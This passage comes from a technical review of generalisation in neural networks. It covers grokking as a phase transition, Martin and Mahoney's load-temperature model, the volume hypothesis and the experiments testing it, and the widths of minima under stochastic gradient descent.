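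The network's error does not jump, even though the transition is first-order and each hidden unit changes abruptly. Once a few units have moved to Φ ≈ ±1, they reduce the remaining loss, which reduces the benefit of moving the others. Units that have moved therefore coexist with units that have not over a range of conditions, as droplets coexist with vapour when water condenses. The network's output changes continuously as more units move.

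The second model adds two numbers modulo a prime, a standard task in grokking experiments. With the prime 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase starts at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, the difference between the output and the correct answer shrinks by 30%. The new weights follow cosine waves, as in a solution Gromov had found for the same task.

This second calculation trains on all 160,801 possible pairs of numbers, so there are no unseen examples. The theory of the first model replaces sums over examples with averages over all inputs, which also removes the difference between training and test error. Both calculations describe how useful features appear, but not why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy.

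### More examples or more training

The equilibrium theory predicts a drop in error as the sample grows, whereas grokking usually means a drop during training on a fixed sample. For a given sample, the free energy and its lowest minimum are fixed, so longer training can only change how close the network is to that minimum. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) blurs this distinction by attributing to Rubin and colleagues the view that the minima exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases. In their theory, the exchange depends on sample size, noise and width, not on training time.

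The two kinds of drop are related because a network can reach the better state only if that state exists, and even then may take a long time to get there. Rubin and colleagues tested this by training 50 networks at each of three widths on 600 examples, for seven million passes through the data. They crossed the equilibrium transition by reducing the number of hidden units from 2,800 to 700. At 700 units, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time, then dropped sharply. The experiment links grokking to the transition, but the theory does not predict how long the delay lasts.

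A delay can also occur without a free-energy barrier. Kinzel describes on-line training, in which every step uses one new example, for a student and a teacher with three hidden units each. Fifteen overlaps describe the state of learning and change according to equations of motion. The overlaps soon approach a point that attracts them from nearly every direction but repels them weakly in one or a few. The error stays almost constant while they drift slowly away from this point, and then falls quickly. Training time and the number of examples increase together here, but the plateau comes from the equations of motion, not from competition between energy and entropy.

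Other explanations of grokking focus on the training process or the solution itself. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network can memorise the examples or learn a general solution, which is more efficient but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first and switches later. This addresses the delay directly, and it is compatible with an equilibrium transition because efficiency can determine the final solution even when the network learns a different one first.

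Liu and colleagues proposed a simplified theory of how internal representations form, and also studied the loss landscape. Žunkovič and Ilievski derived grokking transitions in perceptron-like models trained by gradient descent. Rubin and colleagues object that representation learning is hard to define in models with a single trainable layer. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a trained network and suggested a connection with phase transitions, but did not calculate where a transition should occur. Rubin and colleagues can calculate this for their two models, and they describe a first-order transition as a possible mechanism of grokking.

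## From 2017: does the count explain how deep networks generalise?

In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained leading image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned to give every photograph its assigned label. A network trained this way does no better than chance on new photographs, but networks of the same design recognise new photographs well when trained on the correct labels.

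VC theory guarantees almost nothing for such networks. If a class can fit any labels on m inputs, its VC dimension d is at least m, so a bound of roughly d/m on the error is no better than 1. Fitting the training examples cannot explain the good performance either, since the networks also fit random labels. Perhaps most networks that fit real data generalise well, or perhaps most of the version space generalises badly and training finds the exceptions.

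### Label noise and early stopping in a two-parameter model

Martin and Mahoney replied the same year in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*. They also wanted to explain why the usual ways of preventing overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels, while stopping training early had a substantial effect. In a linear model, a strong enough penalty always closes the gap between training and test error.

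Their model treats a network as a black box with two controls. The first is an effective load,

α = (m − m_rand)/N,

where m_rand is the number of examples with random labels and N is the network's effective capacity. Randomising 10% of the labels reduces α by 10%, because the network still fits all m examples and so N stays about the same. The second control is an effective temperature, which falls as training continues. The random steps of gradient descent resemble thermal motion, although Martin and Mahoney give no formula that converts a number of steps into a temperature.

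Suppose the network has a sudden transition like the binary perceptron's, and clean data put it just above the critical load. Random labels then move it below that load, into a bad phase where it still fits its training examples but generalises poorly. In this picture, the network cannot avoid overfitting in the bad phase unless the temperature changes. Stopping early changes the temperature, and with it the critical load, so it can bring the network back into the good phase.

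Martin and Mahoney support the model by analogy with simpler networks that have such transitions, including the committee machine, the parity machine and the reversed wedge perceptron. They present it as a qualitative explanation and leave numerical predictions to later work. They warn against broad claims about real networks, which have many more controls, such as batch size and learning rate, that interact in complicated ways. They conjecture that every deep network has some phase diagram of this kind, but think this is hard to evaluate because experimental results are so sensitive to the details of training.

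The definition of the load is the weakest part. It treats a random label as a missing one, but a random label forces the network to fit something false, while a missing label imposes no constraint. Fitting labels that a network cannot explain adds errors on new inputs, as on the plateau of the large committee machine. Noise can also remove a transition, as it does in the binary perceptron, instead of moving the network across it. Martin and Mahoney add that the capacity N of realistic networks grows with m. If N is proportional to m, the load depends only on the fraction of correct labels, so more data would not increase it.

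An experiment could settle this by varying the sample size and the share of random labels separately. If N is fixed, the test error should depend only on the number of correct labels. If N grows with m, the error should depend only on the fraction of labels that are correct. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show whether any steep part of the curve gets steeper, as it should at a phase transition.

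### The claim that most fitting networks are good

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the optimiser matters much less than most researchers think. Its "volume hypothesis" is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find networks that generalise well simply because most of the networks that fit the data do.

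The claim concerns the typical survivor, because the worst survivor of a large network generalises very badly. In a talk on this work, Chiang and colleagues noted that a network with over 10,000 weights can fit its training sample and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. A bound on the worst survivor, like that of Haussler and colleagues, therefore can't explain why large networks generalise.

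The hypothesis makes one claim about the version space and another about training. Even if a network drawn at random from the version space generalises well, gradient descent might find one that generalises much better. Evidence that random draws generalise well therefore does not show that the optimiser is unimportant.

### When a small network explains the data

In 2024 Buzaglo and colleagues proved that random survivors do generalise if a much smaller network could have produced the labels. The core of the argument is short. Let p be the share of all weight settings that reproduce the target exactly. These settings fit every training sample, so the share of settings that survive is never less than p. The settings with an error above ε have an average surviving share of at most (1 − ε)^m. On average, the fraction of the version space with an error above ε is therefore at most

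(1 − ε)^m / p.

This is again a competition between energy and entropy, with m ln(1 − ε) against ln(1/p). The argument doesn't need the annealed approximation, because the surviving share is at least p for every sample, not just on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the learner as choosing from an effective class of about 1/p hypotheses, however many weights the network has.

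Many settings of a large network's weights compute the same function as a small network, which makes p larger than one might expect. Suppose the student has five layers of 1,000 units and the teacher has five layers of ten. The student copies the teacher if ten units in each layer have the right incoming weights, including zeros from the other 990 units. This fixes about 50,000 of the five million weights, and the rest can take any value because they do not affect the output. If each weight is −1, 0 or +1, ln(1/p) is about 55,000, and nearly all of the version space has an error below 10% after about 520,000 examples. Counting all five million weights would give about 52 million examples.

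The same argument explains why the networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues could generalise from correct labels but not from random ones. No small network produces random labels on a large sample, so p is too small for the bound to guarantee anything.

Buzaglo and colleagues' main result requires error-free labels and weights from a discrete set. With continuous weights, a copy of the teacher that needs some weights to be exactly zero has no volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed the restriction to discrete weights by showing that weights close to those of the copy compute nearly the same function, so the copies fill a region with positive volume. The effect of a small change in the weights can grow from layer to layer, which adds a factor for the teacher's depth. For a teacher with d layers of w units and a student with D layers of W units, their bound on the error is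 roughly wdWD/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

They also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the labels, which the student must still fit. If a fraction ρ of the labels is corrupt, the error is at most about Wρ for a suitable number of examples, again up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% of the labels corrupt, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when ρ is well below 1/W.

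The share of random networks that fit the sample could help show whether a small network explains real photographs or text. If some settings reproduce the rule exactly, then as the sample grows this share falls at first but levels off at p or above. If no setting does, it keeps falling towards zero.

### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang and colleagues tested their hypothesis with an optimiser that uses no gradients. They drew all the weights of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them until the network classified every training image correctly. The tasks had two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs, with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. Larger training sets were impractical because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Guessing 32 labels by coin toss, for example, succeeds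 about once in four billion attempts.

Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent, but only when their training losses were similar. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes the loss without changing any classification, so they normalised the weights before grouping the networks by loss. In the talk, they acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses. This is a serious concession, because the volume hypothesis concerns all the networks that fit the training data, in proportion to their volume, not only those with unusually low loss.

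For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues used searches that changed one weight at a time or explored near the best network found so far. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, which shows that gradients are not essential. But these searches do not draw at random from the version space, and Chiang and colleagues did not count them as direct support for the hypothesis.

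Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison, which is that its result depends on the size of the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and compared them with 2,000 guessed networks. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing did not change.

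The large starting weights had made the network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, and training practically stops with some images still close to the boundary between the classes. The large weights don't affect guessing, because rescaling a layer does not change which class the network picks. So for samples this small, the typical network that fits the training data makes more than four times as many errors as the one gradient descent finds.

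Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Increasing the width improved the results of gradient descent, but had almost no effect on the results of guessing or on the probability that a guess fitted the sample. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Increasing the depth made the results of guessing worse and those of gradient descent either worse or no better, which they attributed to the architecture. They expect depth to be more useful with more data, but could not test this by guessing.

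### The comparison with 10,000 examples

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with far more data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and stopped as soon as it fitted all of them. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images.

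There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 images wrong. Only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. A random survivor can be accurate only if the accurate labellings have enough extra volume to make up for their rarity.

Mingard and colleagues estimated these volumes and found that they did. Random survivors had an average error of 1.61%, against 1.88% for gradient descent. If all the images were equally difficult, an average of 1.61 errors would imply that each additional error makes a labelling's volume about 60 times smaller. The number of labellings grows 100-fold from zero errors to one and about 50-fold from one to two, so most survivors make one or two errors.

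The two methods also tended to produce the same labellings. They had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The two methods' probabilities for the common labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason large networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser matters less. They found similar agreement for other networks and tasks. On 301 radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, gradient descent had the lower error, 4.59% against 5.41%.

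The agreement between the labellings provides fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so one can predict the probability of a labelling from the difficulty of each image. If gradient descent and random sampling find the same images difficult, they will produce the same labellings with similar frequencies. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the two methods agree on how difficult each of 100 images is.

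A bigger limitation is that the random survivors were not actual networks. Finding one by guessing weights until a network fit all 10,000 images would be impossible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The hidden features of such networks do not adapt to the data, so the formula may misrepresent the version space of a finite network. Monte Carlo sampling of the actual network's version space, with the same 10,000 images, would test the conclusion directly.

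### Does the gap close with more data?

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the disagreement comes from sample size. They used a version of Wang–Landau sampling to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. This let them study samples of up to 600 images in ten classes, though some runs took more than three weeks. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. They compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the sample with the result of gradient descent adapted to binary weights.

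The table gives the results for their smallest network. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in place of MNIST's handwritten digits. The last column is the error of random survivors divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy, random survivors | Accuracy, gradient descent | Difference (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
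| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

For all three networks and both datasets, the difference in accuracy was smaller with 600 images than with 30. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes more important as the sample grows. The ratio of random survivors' errors to gradient descent's supports this less clearly, since it fell on Fashion-MNIST but rose from 1.7 to 2.2 on MNIST. The choice of optimiser also affects the comparison. When gradient descent used small batches of images instead of the whole sample, it did worse on MNIST, and the ratio for this network fell from 1.6 to 1.4.

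A shrinking difference would not establish the volume hypothesis. As examples accumulate, the networks that still fit them increasingly agree with one another, so the choice among them matters less. In the binary perceptron, no choice is left once only the teacher fits. The optimiser can make a difference only while the version space contains both good and bad networks.

Pakman and colleagues also summarise an experiment with more data by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes using methods from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the most common networks at low training loss did at least as well as those found by carefully tuned gradient descent. In one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

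The evidence on network size is also inconsistent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which each layer is a matrix. They proved that random survivors generalise worse as these networks get wider, and that good generalisation requires gradient descent when the width is large compared with the depth. Adding depth helps random survivors generalise.

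| Study | Random survivors in wider networks | Random survivors in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | almost unchanged | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, up to 600 images | better | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | worse | better |

These studies differ in their tasks, weights and sample sizes, so the table does not show which difference matters. Applying one sampling method to all the architectures, with the same tasks and several sample sizes, would separate the effect of width from those of the other differences.

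For larger networks, researchers have measured the volume around individual trained networks instead of the volume of the whole version space. Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), test the idea that, apart from the loss, the volume of a neighbourhood mainly determines whether gradient descent ends up there. Fan, Sandlund and Ko, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), compare ordinary solutions with "poisoned" ones, which are produced by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. A poisoned network fits the original examples but generalises badly. According to the paper, differences in volume can explain why such solutions never occur in practice.

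This comparison leaves out the number of solutions of each kind. If a poisoned region is a thousand times smaller than a good one, but there are a million times as many poisoned regions, they still have more volume in total. Measuring the volume of a few solutions therefore cannot settle the question without an estimate of how many of each kind there are.

### Gradient descent does not draw at random

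Theory also gives a reason to doubt that training behaves like a random draw. Each step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, uses a small random batch of examples, so it departs from the true downhill direction. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), these steps would sample a Gibbs ensemble if their random part were equally strong in every direction and did not change during training.

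Real training does not meet this condition. The random part comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so its size depends on the direction and the current weights. It also shrinks as the network comes to fit every example, because the individual gradients all become small. Training therefore tends to settle among the fitting networks near its path instead of moving through the whole version space. This is consistent with the large effect of starting weights in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

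Peleg and Hein also tested this more directly by taking networks they had found by guessing, all of which fitted every training image, and training them further by gradient descent. If gradient descent sampled the version space evenly, the average test accuracy would have stayed the same, since the starting networks were a random sample of that space. Instead, accuracy rose in almost every case, to about the level of ordinary training.

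Repeating the test on thousands of examples would do much to resolve the dispute. A Monte Carlo method could supply the starting networks if it ran long enough to sample the version space fairly. If further training left their average error unchanged, the volume of good networks would be enough to explain generalisation. Any fall in error would measure how much the optimiser contributes.

### Wide minima as another kind of entropy

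Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, also used the terms energy and entropy, but their entropy is the width of a single minimum of the training loss, not the number of hypotheses at a given generalisation error. A minimum is wide if the weights can change considerably without increasing the loss much.

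They approximated the loss around each minimum by a bowl. If λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the bowl's width in that direction is proportional to 1/√λᵢ. Multiplying the widths, taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of weights N gives the entropy

s = −(1/2N) Σ ln λᵢ.

Let u be the average penalty per training example at the minimum, and α the number of examples per weight. Apart from a term for the prior distribution of the weights, the free energy is

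F = u − s/α.

The shortage of data, 1/α, plays the role of temperature. Suppose one minimum fits the data perfectly, while a wider one has a penalty of 0.02 but an entropy higher by 0.05. The wider minimum has the lower free energy only below 2.5 examples per weight. With little data, a Bayesian learner should therefore accept some training error in exchange for a wider minimum.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues argued that the noise in gradient descent also favours wide minima. Near a minimum, the variance of the noise is approximately proportional to the curvature and inversely proportional to the batch size. Random steps are therefore about ten times as large in a direction with 100 times the curvature, which helps the network escape narrow minima.

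In their first experiment, they trained a network with 1,320 weights to tell aeroplanes from cars in 500 small photographs. They compared ordinary gradient descent on batches of 50 images, gradient descent without noise, and a version with artificial noise that was as strong as the noise from batches for each weight, but independent between weights. Over 50 runs of each method, ordinary gradient descent found the minima with the highest average entropy. This suggests that correlations between the noise in different weights matter, as well as the noise's strength.

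The second experiment used 2,000 new photographs to test the networks from 50 runs of ordinary gradient descent. All the networks fitted the training set, but those in wider minima tended to make fewer errors on the new photographs. This correlation is among runs of one method, and the first experiment compared the entropies that the three methods reached, not their test errors. The two experiments together therefore do not show that the noise caused better generalisation.

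The measurement of width is also doubtful. About 10% of the curvatures were slightly negative, which should not happen at a true minimum, and many others were close to zero. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues discarded every curvature smaller in magnitude than the most negative one. This removed the flattest directions, which contribute most to the volume and which Watanabe's theory of singular models is largely meant to measure. The researchers acknowledged this problem and suggested using methods from molecular simulation to measure the full volume.

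Their own analysis of linear networks suggests another explanation for the correlation. In a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but the loss is about 50 times as sharply curved at the second pair. Width therefore cannot determine generalisation by itself. They also trained slightly larger linear networks on five examples with ten inputs each. Test error was lower when the weights were smaller overall. Minima with smaller weights were also wider, as long as the two layers started with weights of similar size. When the layers started with weights of very different sizes, the correlation between width and test error weakened, but the correlation between weight size and test error did not.

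One could separate the two explanations by repeating the photograph experiment with ordinary and artificial noise and comparing the test errors of networks whose weights are equally large. If the advantage of ordinary noise disappeared, weight size would be the better explanation. If it remained, one could then check whether it follows the full volume of the minima, including the flat directions.
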